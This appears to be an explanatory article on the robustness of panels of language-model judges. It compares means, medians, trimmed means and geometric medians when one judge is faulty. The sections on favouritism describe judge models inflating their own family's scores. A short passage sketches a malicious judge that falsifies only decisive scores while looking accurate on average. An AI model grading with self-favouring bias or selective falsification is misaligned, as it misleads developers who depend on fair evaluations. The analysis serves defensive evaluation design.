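# How panels of automated judges withstand one faulty or malicious judge

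## What a panel of automated judges is and how one member can go wrong

An automated judge is a language model that grades what another language model has written. Developers use such judges to rank models, choose training data and decide which version of a system to keep, because human graders are slow and expensive. In a panel, several judges assess the same answer, and their scores are combined into one verdict by a rule such as an average or a majority vote. Developers use panels because single judges make mistakes, but a panel also has more members that can fail. One faulty judge can ruin the verdict under some combining rules and barely change it under others.

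### From an answer to a score

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), which treats panels as a problem in robust statistics, describes a judge as a chain in which the model is only one part. The chain starts with a question and its answer. A scoring instruction, or rubric, specifies the qualities to grade, the scale and the format of the reply. Software inserts the answer into this instruction and sends it to the model, which writes a reply. Finally, a small program called a parser looks for the numbers in the reply and extracts the score. The parser matters as much as the model because it often returns a fixed fallback score, such as zero, when the reply is a refusal or is badly formatted. Scores can also vary between runs, even at a temperature of zero (the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output), because the software that serves the model is not fully deterministic.

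Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere introduced the panel in its current form in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They distinguish three tasks for a judge: grading one answer on its own, checking an answer against a reference, and choosing the better of two answers. Their panel had three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They combined "correct" or "incorrect" verdicts by vote and averaged scores from 1 to 5, because three judges on a five-point scale often produce no majority.

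Verga and colleagues' main complaint about a single judge was favouritism. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among a list of chatbots, while human voters ranked it fourth. GPT-4's grades also varied with the wording of the instruction. The study measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and reaches 1 when two graders always agree. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4's kappa ranged from 0.518 to 0.725 depending on the wording. With the standard wording, GPT-4 scored 0.627, while the panel scored 0.763 at about one seventh of GPT-4's price. On another question set, Haiku alone scored 0.873 and the panel 0.867. The case for a panel is that nobody knows in advance which single judge will be best. Verga and colleagues did not test what happens when one of the three judges breaks.

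### The faults

The simplest fault is a constant offset, as when a judge takes two points off every answer. This fault is common and can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Compared with the human scores, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points too high on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points too low. An update can change a model's offset. On the same essays, the average score fell by 133 points between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. A whole panel can also share an offset. The three-model jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) was consistently stricter than panels of human experts. Neither an average nor a median can remove an offset that every member has, so the researchers calibrated the jury on 300 expert scores.

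Educational testing has a standard way to separate a strict judge from a bad answer, the many-facet Rasch model, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to language models that grade summaries:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the judge, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension in question, and τ is the difficulty of moving from score *c* to the next one up. Only ρ captures how one judge differs from another, and this relies on each judge being about equally strict with good and bad work.

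That presumption can fail, because a judge may compress the scale, and adding a fixed number of points to its scores will not correct that. Sunkavalli's models gave the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points more than the human graders had, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Part of this is an artefact, because human scores also contain errors, and sorting essays by an error-prone score produces some apparent compression. Sunkavalli therefore took four sets of English essays that two people had marked independently, sorted the essays by the first marker's scores and compared the models' scores with the second marker's. The compression remained on two sets and disappeared on the third, while on the fourth the models stretched the scale instead.

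A judge's favouritism towards its own model family has to be separated from the quality of that family's answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four. They held the family of the answer fixed and compared the judges, and found that every family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look badly biased and Yi almost fair, but only because Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. Familiarity may be part of the reason for the favouritism. Text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to it, and controlling for this shrank the effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim that it is the cause.

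Other measurements mostly agree. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, although that figure includes answers the judge wrote. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges after controlling for quality, but a small Llama model marked its own answers down.

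Some faults are unrelated to a judge's taste, such as a reply that the software can't read. This happens anywhere from almost never to a third of the time, depending on the judge and the task. If the parser records an unreadable reply as zero, it looks the same as a real score of zero for a worthless answer. Whoever writes the software decides how to handle these replies. In *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), the script behind the published results would have entered a zero for any juror whose output stayed unreadable after several retries (none did), while another part of the same code base leaves such a juror out.

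Acharya and colleagues add two cruder faults. One judge gives nearly the maximum score to everything, which they attribute to sycophancy. Another reverses its 0-to-10 scale, so an answer worth 8 gets a 2 and one worth 1 gets a 9. The error is largest for very good and very bad answers, since an answer worth 5 still gets a 5.

The worst case is a judge that misgrades only selected answers. An attacker who controls one judge could let it grade 990 of 1,000 answers honestly and falsify the other ten where a wrong score would change the result. The judge's average agreement with human graders would still look normal. Acharya and colleagues define the contamination rate as a share of outputs rather than of judges, which suits this case. But their model assumes that the faulty outputs are random, whereas an attacker would choose them.

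### What "reliable" can mean

How much these faults matter depends on how the verdict is used, because a panel can serve one use well and another very badly. A user may want a combined score that stays close to the true score. Someone comparing two models needs only the better answer to win, and someone applying a quality threshold needs the pass or fail decision to be correct.

Correlation with human scores doesn't detect a judge that scores every essay too high or too low by the same amount. Sunkavalli's twelve judges look nearly interchangeable by this measure, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differ at a pass mark of 600. When Amazon's Nova Lite was the judge, 56% of all essays got a passing score from humans but a failing score from the judge. Correcting its average offset using 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed when they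 should have failed.

Favouritism, by contrast, may shift a score by only a few percentage points, but that is enough to decide close contests. Awuni and colleagues measured an average lift of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent chatbots in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking. When they compared panels of different composition with one that balanced the four families, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed.

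A judge that gives every answer a 10 does not change a ranking by average score, because it adds the same amount to every answer's average. But it raises every average, which can push a bad answer over a threshold.

### Five judges, one of them unknown

How far one judge can move a panel's score depends on the rule for combining scores. Suppose five judges score an answer from 0 to 10. Four are honest and give 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the fifth gives *x*, which can be any score on the scale. The mean is (28 + *x*)/5, so the fifth judge can place it anywhere from 5.6 to 7.6. The median, the middle score of the five, is 7 whatever *x* is. The fifth judge can lower the minimum from 6 to as little as 0 but cannot raise it.

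With a pass mark of 6, a single zero from the parser can pull the mean low enough to fail an answer that all four honest judges would pass. It can also make a worse answer win. Suppose the same four judges each give a second answer one point less, for scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7, and the fifth judge gives it a 6. Its mean is 6.0, higher than the better answer's 5.6. Using the median instead of the mean corrects both errors, but using the minimum does not.

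Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can push a rule's output arbitrarily far, or to the end of the scale if the scale has ends. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis and the finite-sample version to David Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983. As *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) explains, one bad value can move a mean arbitrarily far, whereas the median holds until about half the values are bad, and no rule of its kind can do better. For five judges, the median's breakdown point is three fifths. The breakdown point is sometimes defined instead as the largest share of bad inputs a rule can withstand, as in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019), and is then two fifths for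 the same median.

The breakdown point marks where a rule's output becomes worthless, but it doesn't measure how wrong the output can be before that. Suppose four honest judges give a 7 and a fifth judge is faulty. If the parser lets a stray 10,000 through, the mean of the five scores jumps to about 2,006. If the parser rejects everything outside 0 to 10, one judge can shift the mean by at most two points, and the mean reaches 10 only when all five judges give a 10. By the definition, the mean is now harder to break than the median, yet a single 0 still pulls it down from 7 to 5.6. Statisticians measure this kind of error with the maximum bias, which *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) defines as the furthest that a given share of corruption can move the estimate. Plotting the maximum bias for every share gives the maxbias curve, which *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) describes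 as a refined account of robustness.

*No-Harm-Jury* claims that with five jurors and at most two bad ones, the median of all five scores equals the median of the three good ones. This holds if one bad juror scores too high and the other too low, but it can fail if both err in the same direction. If the good jurors give 6, 7 and 8 and both bad ones give 10, the median of all five is 8, while the median of the good three is 7. The panel's median has not broken down, and it is still within the range of the good jurors' scores, but it is one point too high.

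An error of one point is small, but the error grows with the honest spread, the distance between the honest judges' scores. For example, the four honest judges might split, giving 3, 3, 8 and 8.

| Honest scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.6 to 7.6 | 7 | 0 to 6 |
| 3, 3, 8, 8 | 4.4 to 6.4 | 3 to 8 | 0 to 3 |

The fifth judge can now set the median to any value from 3 to 8 by giving that value as its score. There is still only one bad judge, and the breakdown point is still three fifths. In the first case, the cluster of honest scores around 7 protected the median, but here no honest score lies between 3 and 8. The mean moves by the same two points as before, because one judge out of five can shift it by a fifth of the scale however the others vote. A mean near 5.5 may still be wrong, however. If two of the honest judges spotted a serious error that the other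 two missed, the right score is 3.

The best rule for combining scores depends on how far apart the honest judges are, whether scores stay within the scale, how many judges fail, whether they fail together, and which kind of mistake does more harm. People who build panels take four approaches. Some average the scores, as Verga and colleagues did on a 1-to-5 scale, because they want to use what every judge knows and accept that each one can shift the result slightly. Others take the median so that the majority overrules an outlier, as in *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations in which two judges can overrule a third who is unusually strict or lenient. A third group worries most about undeserved high scores. It takes the lowest score, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does with its two judges, or gives every judge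 a veto, as *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) does for database code. A fourth group holds that judges differ too much in quality, and share too many errors, to count equally. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how much weight each judge deserves from the pattern of scores.

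## The case for averaging the scores

An average uses the size of every judge's score, while a vote or a median discards some of that information. Suppose three judges give one answer 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale and give another answer 3, 4 and 4. The two answers tie under a majority vote or a median, which are both 4 for each answer, but their means are 4.33 and 3.67. People average scores to keep that difference, but a faulty score then counts as much as any other.

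### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose an answer has true quality *q*, and judge *i* gives it the score *q* + *eᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is the judge's error. Suppose also that the errors are zero on average, that they all have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and that they are independent, so that knowing one judge's error would not help anyone predict another's. The mean of *n* scores is then *q* plus the mean of the *n* errors. Variances of independent errors add up, and dividing a quantity by *n* divides its variance by *n*²:

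$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If each judge is typically off by 1.5 points, the mean of five judges' scores is typically off by 0.67 points, and the mean of nine by 0.5.

Equal weights are the best choice under these assumptions. A weighted average whose weights *wᵢ* sum to 1 has variance σ²Σ*wᵢ*², which is smallest when every weight is 1/*n*. The mean also has a lower variance than the median if the errors follow a normal distribution. With five scores, the variance is 0.2σ² for the mean and 0.287σ² for the median. Even the median of seven scores has a slightly higher variance (0.210σ²) than the mean of five. In a control experiment by Acharya and colleagues, averaging likewise did slightly better than the robust rules when the added errors were noisy but unbiased.

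Real judges break all of these assumptions to some degree. If some judges are much noisier than others, a plain mean can be worse than the best judge alone. For example, the mean of two judges with error variances of 1 and 9 has a variance of 2.5. Unequal noise matters less in a large panel. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) compared weighted and unweighted pooling of judges' preferences and found that weighting always did at least as well, but its lead shrank as judges were added. The lack of independence is a more serious problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones.

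Averaging also leaves any bias that the judges share, and a shared instruction can create one. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate how toxic sentences were. When the instruction asked for a score from −3 to 3, the models' scores averaged 0.31 points too high after conversion to a 1-to-7 scale. Adding more judges with the same instruction would not have removed this bias. Biases that point in different directions do partly cancel, which is a reason to average different models instead of asking one model several times. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated runs of one judge had a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 between judges. Averaging ten runs of a single judge would therefore have left the larger source of disagreement in place.

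### What the early evidence supports

In their 2024 panel, Verga and colleagues took a majority vote on five of six datasets, all five of them question answering, so the finding that the panel had a higher kappa than GPT-4 applies to voting. Later authors tend to credit them with averaging throughout. Acharya and colleagues, for instance, say the panel reports the arithmetic mean.

Verga and colleagues averaged the scores only on Chatbot Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Each judge compared a chatbot's answer with a baseline answer and gave a preference score from 1 to 5. The panel's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking by human voters, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 and 0.883 for the best single member of the panel. By Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs are in the right order, the panel scored 0.778 and GPT-4 0.667. Nine chatbots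 make 36 pairs, so the panel had four pairs in the wrong order and GPT-4 had six, which is thin evidence for averaging in general. They also tried a majority vote that fell back on the average when there was no majority, and got the same overall ranking.

The paper's appendix includes an unintended test of a faulty judge. The researchers gave the panel an instruction that had improved GPT-4's grading. GPT-3.5's kappa fell from 0.729 to 0.509, Command R's fell from 0.734 to 0.687, and Haiku's rose slightly to 0.757. The panel's kappa fell from 0.763 to 0.699, which was worse than Haiku's alone. Averaging did not cause this drop, because the panel was voting, and in a vote of three a bad judge decides every case on which the other two disagree.

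Other work gives averaging more direct support. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) has several models score one another's answers and picks the answer with the highest average. This worked better than using a single model as the judge, although learned weights did better still. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) pooled scores across reworded versions of an instruction rather than across judges. The average correlated better with human scores than the most common score did on all three datasets (0.54 against 0.47, 0.55 against 0.44, and 0.54 against 0.44), though the confidence intervals overlap on two of them. A rule that requires more than half of the versions to agree had the highest correlations, but it probably benefits from leaving out the hard cases. With the average filling in the cases without agreement, the rule did better than plain averaging on one dataset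 and worse on two.

Averaging sometimes gives the same ranking as a voting method. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which checks whether answers stick to a supplied document, averages the scores of three judges. Its developers also merged the judges' separate rankings with a Condorcet method, which orders models by head-to-head majorities, and got the same order.

### Strict and lenient judges leave the ranking alone

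The mean is especially useful for ranking because a judge's consistent leniency or strictness doesn't change the differences between answers' mean scores. If each judge *j* adds a constant *cⱼ* to every score, positive if the judge is lenient and negative if it is strict, every answer's mean shifts by the average of these constants. This shift cancels when one answer's mean is subtracted from another's.

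Neither the median nor the minimum guarantees this. Take three judges and two answers, A and B, and suppose the first judge becomes four points more lenient towards both:

| First judge | Scores for A | Scores for B | Means (A, B) | Medians (A, B) | Minimums (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 6, 6, 4 | 3, 5, 7 | 5.33, 5.00 | 6, 5 | 4, 3 |
| Four points lenient | 10, 6, 4 | 7, 5, 7 | 6.67, 6.33 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 |

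When the first judge is calibrated, A wins under all three rules. When it is lenient, A still leads by a third of a point on the mean, but B wins on the median and the minimum. The first judge still scores A three points higher than B. Its leniency has only changed which judge's score is in the middle and which is the lowest.

Differences in severity are large enough to matter. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded conversations by all eleven. The harshest judge gave an average of 0.404 and the most lenient 0.720, a gap slightly wider than that between the worst and best models. A judge's severity can also be nearly constant across the models it grades. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. Of its three judges, Gemini gave higher scores across the board and Qwen lower ones, but all three put the same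 model first and largely agreed on the order of the other six.

The cancellation works only if the same judges grade every answer. *DLawBench* excludes a judge from grading models by its own vendor and averages the two judges that remain. Suppose the three judges have offsets of +1, 0 and −1, which cancel for a model that all three grade. A model from the lenient judge's vendor gets only the offsets 0 and −1, so its average is half a point lower than that of an equally good model graded by all three. Replacing a judge causes the same problem over time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of FACTS Grounding with the same prompts but new judge models, so scores from the two versions are not safely comparable.

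Favouritism does not cancel either, because it raises only one model's scores. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of the three judges, which by itself would have been harmless, but it was much less strict with its own work. After correcting for its severity and for the quality of that work, the researchers found a bonus of 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place. They concluded that this one judge had produced the order at the top of the pooled ranking.

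Averaging can still dilute favouritism. The largest self-preference in *Composition, Not Conversation* was 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, for the weakest model in the study. Averaged over eleven judges, it would come to a little over one point.

### How far one bad judge can move the result

Let *h* be the average of the *n* − 1 honest scores and *x* the score of the bad judge. The mean is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{(n-1)h + x}{n}$$

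If one bad judge in a panel of *n* can give any number as a score, it can move the mean to any value. If scores must fall on a scale whose ends are *K* apart, it can move the mean by at most *K*/*n*, and *f* bad judges can move it by at most *fK*/*n*. Most faults do less damage than that. For example, a judge that takes two points off every answer lowers the mean of a five-judge panel by 0.4.

For a comparison between two answers, what matters is how big a lead the bad judges can overturn. Suppose the honest judges give answer A an average of *a* and answer B a lower average of *b*. The worst the *f* bad judges can do is give A the lowest score on the scale and B the highest. Counting from the bottom of the scale, A then has a total of (*n* − *f*)*a*, and B has (*n* − *f*)*b* + *fK*. A still wins if its total is larger, which means

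$$a - b > \frac{fK}{n-f}$$

With one bad judge out of five and a ten-point scale, the honest judges must prefer A by more than 10/4 = 2.5 points.

| Judges | Range of the mean, one bad judge | Lead needed, one bad judge | Lead needed, two bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 5.00 | No lead is enough |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 6.67 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.86 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.11 |

Once half the judges are bad, the required lead is at least as long as the whole scale, so no honest preference is safe.

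These figures assume that the bad judge gives A the lowest possible score and B the highest. If it prefers B by only *d* points, *d* replaces *K*. In a panel of five, a judge that favours B by one point can overturn a lead of less than 0.25 points. The mean therefore protects clear preferences very well against mild faults, but gives narrow preferences almost no protection against a malicious judge.

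### The objection that one judge can dictate the average

The best-known argument against averaging comes from distributed machine learning, where many computers, called workers, train one model together. Each worker proposes a change to the model's parameters, and a central server combines the proposals, usually by averaging them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) asked in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* what happens if some workers are "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything, know what the others have sent and can collude.

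A single malicious worker can control the output of any linear rule, which multiplies each worker's proposal by a fixed nonzero weight and adds up the results. The plain mean is one such rule. To get the output it wants, the malicious worker subtracts the weighted sum of the other proposals from that output, divides by its own weight and sends the answer. The server could prevent this by giving that worker a weight of zero, but it would have to know which worker is malicious.

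The argument applies directly to a panel. Suppose four honest judges give scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, a total of 28. A malicious fifth judge can bring the mean to 2 by submitting −18, which makes the total 10, or to 10 by submitting 22, which makes the total 50.

The defence of averaging starts from the fact that both numbers are impossible on a scale from 0 to 10. If the software clips every score, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 10 becomes 10, the malicious judge can again move the average only between 5.6 and 7.6. Clipping and then averaging is not a linear rule, so the theorem does not apply to it. The malicious judge can still choose the exact average within that range, for example by submitting a 3 to get 6.2.

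Clipping also answers a claim by Acharya and colleagues that even a small contamination rate gives the mean an unlimited bias. They derive the average error as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i(\mu_i - q)$$

where αᵢ is the share of judge *i*'s outputs that are faulty and μᵢ is the average of those faulty outputs. The bias has no limit because μᵢ has none. With clipped scores, however, μᵢ and *q* can differ by no more than *K*, so the bias is at most *K* times the panel's average contamination rate. The unlimited case is not pure theory, since parsers do let impossible numbers through. On a rubric that ran from 0 to 4, the lowest score in Acharya and colleagues' own data was −1. But a developer can fix this with one line of code.

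Blanchard and colleagues had no such easy fix, because changes to a model's parameters have no fixed range like a 0-to-10 score. In their setting, faults could also accumulate over many rounds of training, whereas a panel grading a finished answer combines its scores only once.

The same reasoning favours equal weights. In a weighted average, a bad judge can move the result by up to its weight times *K*, so a judge with half the total weight can move it by half the scale. If nobody knows which judge will fail, the plain mean has the smallest worst-case shift of any weighted average.

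Clipping has drawbacks. It leaves a false zero unchanged, because zero is a valid score. It turns a stray 10,000 into a 10, the top score, although such a number is a sign of a broken parser. Repeating the request would be better. Clipping can also stop a judge's constant offset from canceling out when answers are compared. If a judge is four points too lenient, an answer worth 8 gets a 10 instead of a 12, while an answer worth 5 gets a 9, so a real lead of three points shrinks to one.

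### When the damage is small enough to accept

A simple way to gauge a fault is to compare it with the panel's ordinary error. In a panel of *n* judges, a fault of *d* points in one judge's score moves the mean by *d*/*n*, while random errors of typical size σ in each score typically move it by σ/√*n*. The fault has the smaller effect when *d* is below σ√*n*. For five judges that are each typically 1.5 points off, this limit is about 3.4 points, so a judge that is two points too strict is well within it, but one that gives a zero to an answer worth 7 exceeds it.

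This comparison holds for a single answer. Averaged over a thousand answers, random errors almost vanish, but a systematic fault stays the same size. Many faults are only occasional, however, which limits their effect. If a judge fails on a share *p* of the answers, it can move the panel's overall average by at most *pK*/*n*. In Acharya and colleagues' data from a multilingual test set, the judges' replies were unreadable 3.4% of the time on average and 33% of the time for the worst judge. In a panel of five (*n* = 5) on a ten-point scale (*K* = 10), one judge failing at the average rate could lower the overall average by at most 0.07 points, and one failing at the worst rate by at most 0.66. A drop of 0.07 is usually tolerable, but a drop of 0.66 is big enough to reorder a leaderboard if the failures fall mostly on one model's answers.

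A malicious judge that falsifies only the decisive scores, however, can shift the average for each of those answers by as much as the full *K*/*n*. Limiting that shift to half a point on a ten-point scale takes twenty judges. In a panel of three, one judge can shift the average by a third of the scale.

A developer can often tell from the actual scores whether a single judge could have decided the verdict. The developer recomputes the mean once for each judge, leaving that judge out. If at most one judge is bad, at least one of these averages contains only honest scores. So if answer A beats answer B in all of them, the honest judges also prefer A on average. The same check works for a pass mark. Scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 0 fail on the mean at a pass mark of 6. Leaving out the 0 gives 7, a pass, while leaving out the 8 gives 5, a fail. The verdict depends on one judge, so a person should look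 at the answer. Scores of 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9 pass whichever judge is left out. The check needs no further model calls, and it lets a developer with a small panel use the mean where the judges broadly agree and send only the disputed answers to a human grader.

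## The case for the median and other robust estimates

A bad score shifts the mean in proportion to its error, but it can shift the median only so far. Once the bad score has passed the middle honest scores, making it more extreme does not move the median any further. Some people prefer the median because this limit holds for every kind of fault and does not depend on knowing which judge is faulty.

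### Why the median stays among the honest scores

Suppose *n* judges score an answer and *f* of them are bad. Let *s*₍ₖ₎ be the *k*-th smallest of all *n* scores, and let *h*₍ₖ₎ be the *k*-th smallest of the *n* − *f* honest scores. Then

$$h_{(k-f)} \le s_{(k)} \le h_{(k)} \qquad \text{if } f \le \min(k-1,\; n-k)$$

The upper limit holds because at least *k* honest scores are no higher than *h*₍ₖ₎, so the *k*-th smallest of all the scores cannot exceed it. For the lower limit, at most *f* of the *k* smallest scores overall are bad, so at least *k* − *f* of them are honest. None of these is above *s*₍ₖ₎, so the (*k* − *f*)-th smallest honest score cannot be above it. The condition on *f* only ensures that both honest scores exist.

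Bad judges can push *s*₍ₖ₎ to either limit. It equals *h*₍ₖ₋f₎ if they all score below every honest judge, and *h*₍ₖ₎ if they all score above every honest judge.

With an odd number of judges, the median is the score in position *k* = (*n* + 1)/2. The condition then becomes *f* ≤ (*n* − 1)/2, which means the bad judges must be a minority.

| Judges | Bad judges | The median lies between |
|---|---|---|
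| 3 | 1 | the two honest scores |
| 5 | 1 | the 2nd and 3rd of four honest scores |
| 5 | 2 | the lowest and highest of three honest scores |
| 9 | 1 | the 4th and 5th of eight honest scores |
| 9 | 2 | the 3rd and 5th of seven honest scores |
| 9 | 4 | the lowest and highest of five honest scores |

This explains why the median stayed at 7 when the honest scores were 6, 7, 7 and 8, because the second and third are both 7. It also shows that a panel of three guarantees little, since one bad judge can put the median anywhere between the two honest scores, however far apart they are.

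The limits hold without clipping, because a stray score of 10,000 counts only as the highest score. They also apply to pass marks. With an odd number of judges, the median reaches the pass mark exactly when most judges' scores do, so applying it to the median is the same as taking a majority vote. One bad judge out of five can change the result only if the honest judges are split two against two.

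### The trimmed mean and the need to guess

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The developer drops the *g* lowest and the *g* highest scores and averages the rest. If *g* is at least *f*, the rule above limits every remaining score and therefore their average.

With five judges, one of them bad, and *g* = 1, the result lies between the average of the three lowest honest scores and the average of the three highest. These two averages differ by a third of the distance between the lowest and highest honest scores. The table shows how far one bad judge can move each rule's result on a scale from 0 to 10.

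| Honest scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.60 to 7.60 | 6.67 to 7.33 | 7 |
| 3, 3, 8, 8 | 4.40 to 6.40 | 4.67 to 6.33 | 3 to 8 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4.00 to 6.00 | 3.33 to 6.67 | 0 to 10 |

The trimmed mean is almost as steady as the median when the honest judges agree, and much steadier when they split. In the second row, the bad judge can move the trimmed mean by 1.67 points and the median by 5. But when the honest scores span more than six points, as in the third row, the plain mean moves less than the trimmed mean.

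It is hard to choose *g*, the number of scores to drop at each end. Suppose three honest judges give 6, 7 and 8 and two bad judges both give 10. Dropping one score at each end leaves 7, 8 and 10, which average 8.33, higher than any honest score. Dropping two at each end leaves only the median, 8. In a panel of three, even *g* = 1 leaves only the median, so there is no option between the plain mean and the median.

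Acharya and colleagues object to a version of the trimmed mean that drops the scores farthest from the panel's average. Trimming less than the contamination rate leaves bad scores in, and trimming more removes honest ones. In their simulation with 30% contamination, trimming 15% gave a larger error than the geometric median, however large the panel was.

Even a developer who knows the contamination rate cannot choose a *g* that suits every answer. If each score has a 30% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, a panel of five has no faulty scores on 17% of answers, one on 36%, two on 31%, and three or more on 16%.

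### Scores on several attributes

Judges often grade several attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each judge's output is then a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Two common methods extend the median to such points.

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each attribute separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the judges' points:

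$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - s_i \rVert$$

With a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With two or more, there is no general formula for it, so Acharya and colleagues use a reweighting method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937. The method starts from the mean of the judges' points. It weights each point by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops moving. If the estimate lands on a judge's point, the program uses a tiny fixed distance to avoid dividing by zero. The calculation takes microseconds.

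For example, suppose an answer is worth (2.5, 2.5) on two scales from 0 to 5. Two honest judges give (2.4, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4), and a bad judge gives (0, 5). The mean is (1.67, 3.33). The bad judge's scores are farthest from the mean, so their share of the weight falls from 33% to 20%, and the next estimate is (2.00, 3.00). Their share then falls to 11%, and the estimate moves to (2.21, 2.79). Further steps bring it to (2.4, 2.6), which is the geometric median.

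The coordinate-wise median is also (2.4, 2.6), because 2.4 is the middle of 0, 2.4 and 2.6, and 2.6 is the middle of 2.4, 2.6 and 5. Acharya and colleagues use a bad judge at (0, 5) to argue for the geometric median. Both 0 and 5 are valid scores, they point out, so nothing looks wrong on either attribute alone. But the coordinate-wise median does not have to recognise a bad score to resist it. Which of the two medians does better depends on how the honest judges disagree:

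| Honest judges | Bad judge | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 2.6), (2.6, 2.4) | (0, 5) | (1.67, 3.33) | (2.4, 2.6) | (2.4, 2.6) |
| (2, 2), (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (1.67, 3.33) | (2, 3) | (2.21, 2.79) |
| (2, 2.5), (3, 2.5) | (2.5, 5) | (2.5, 3.33) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.79) |

In the second row, one honest judge is stricter than the other on both attributes. The bad judge pulls the coordinate-wise median to the strict judge's score on the first attribute and to the lenient judge's score on the second, a combination that neither honest judge gave. The geometric median stays closer to (2.5, 2.5). In the third row, the honest judges agree on the second attribute and the bad judge is wrong only there. The error doesn't affect the coordinate-wise median, but it makes the geometric median 0.29 too high.

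The geometric median also depends on the scale used for each attribute. An attribute scored out of 100 would count far more than one scored out of 5, so a developer has to put the attributes on a common scale first. The coordinate-wise median does not require this step.

### How far bad judges can drag the geometric median

Acharya and colleagues build their theory on a result that Stanislav Minsker published in 2015. Suppose a share *a* of the judges is bad, with *a* below one half, and every honest judge's point lies within a distance *r* of the truth. Then the geometric median lies within *Cr* of the truth, where

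$$C = \frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-2a}}$$

*C* is 1.03 when a fifth of the judges are bad, 1.15 when a third are, and 1.34 at 40%. It grows without limit as *a* approaches one half.

The proof considers a point *P* at a distance *D* from the truth and asks what happens if it moves a small step towards the truth. Seen from *P*, all the honest judges lie in a cone around the direction of the truth. The half-angle γ of this cone satisfies sin γ = *r*/*D*, so the cone is narrow if *P* is far away. For each unit of distance moved, *P* gets closer to every honest judge by at least cos γ, and farther from every bad judge by at most 1. Averaged over the panel, the distance to the judges changes by at most

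$$a - (1-a)\cos\gamma$$

This is zero when *D* = *Cr*, because cos γ is then *a*/(1 − *a*). If *P* is farther away, cos γ is larger and the change is negative. Moving towards the truth would then reduce the total distance, so *P* cannot be the geometric median.

The coordinate-wise median has a slightly worse error limit than the geometric median. In a panel of three with one bad judge, each attribute's median lies between the two honest scores, so its squared error is at most the sum of the two honest judges' squared errors. If each honest judge's total error is at most *r*, the total error of the coordinate-wise median is at most 1.41*r*, compared with 1.15*r* for the geometric median.

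Since *C* is close to 1 unless nearly half the judges are bad, the guarantee depends mostly on *r*. If the honest judges are far from the truth, the geometric median may be too.

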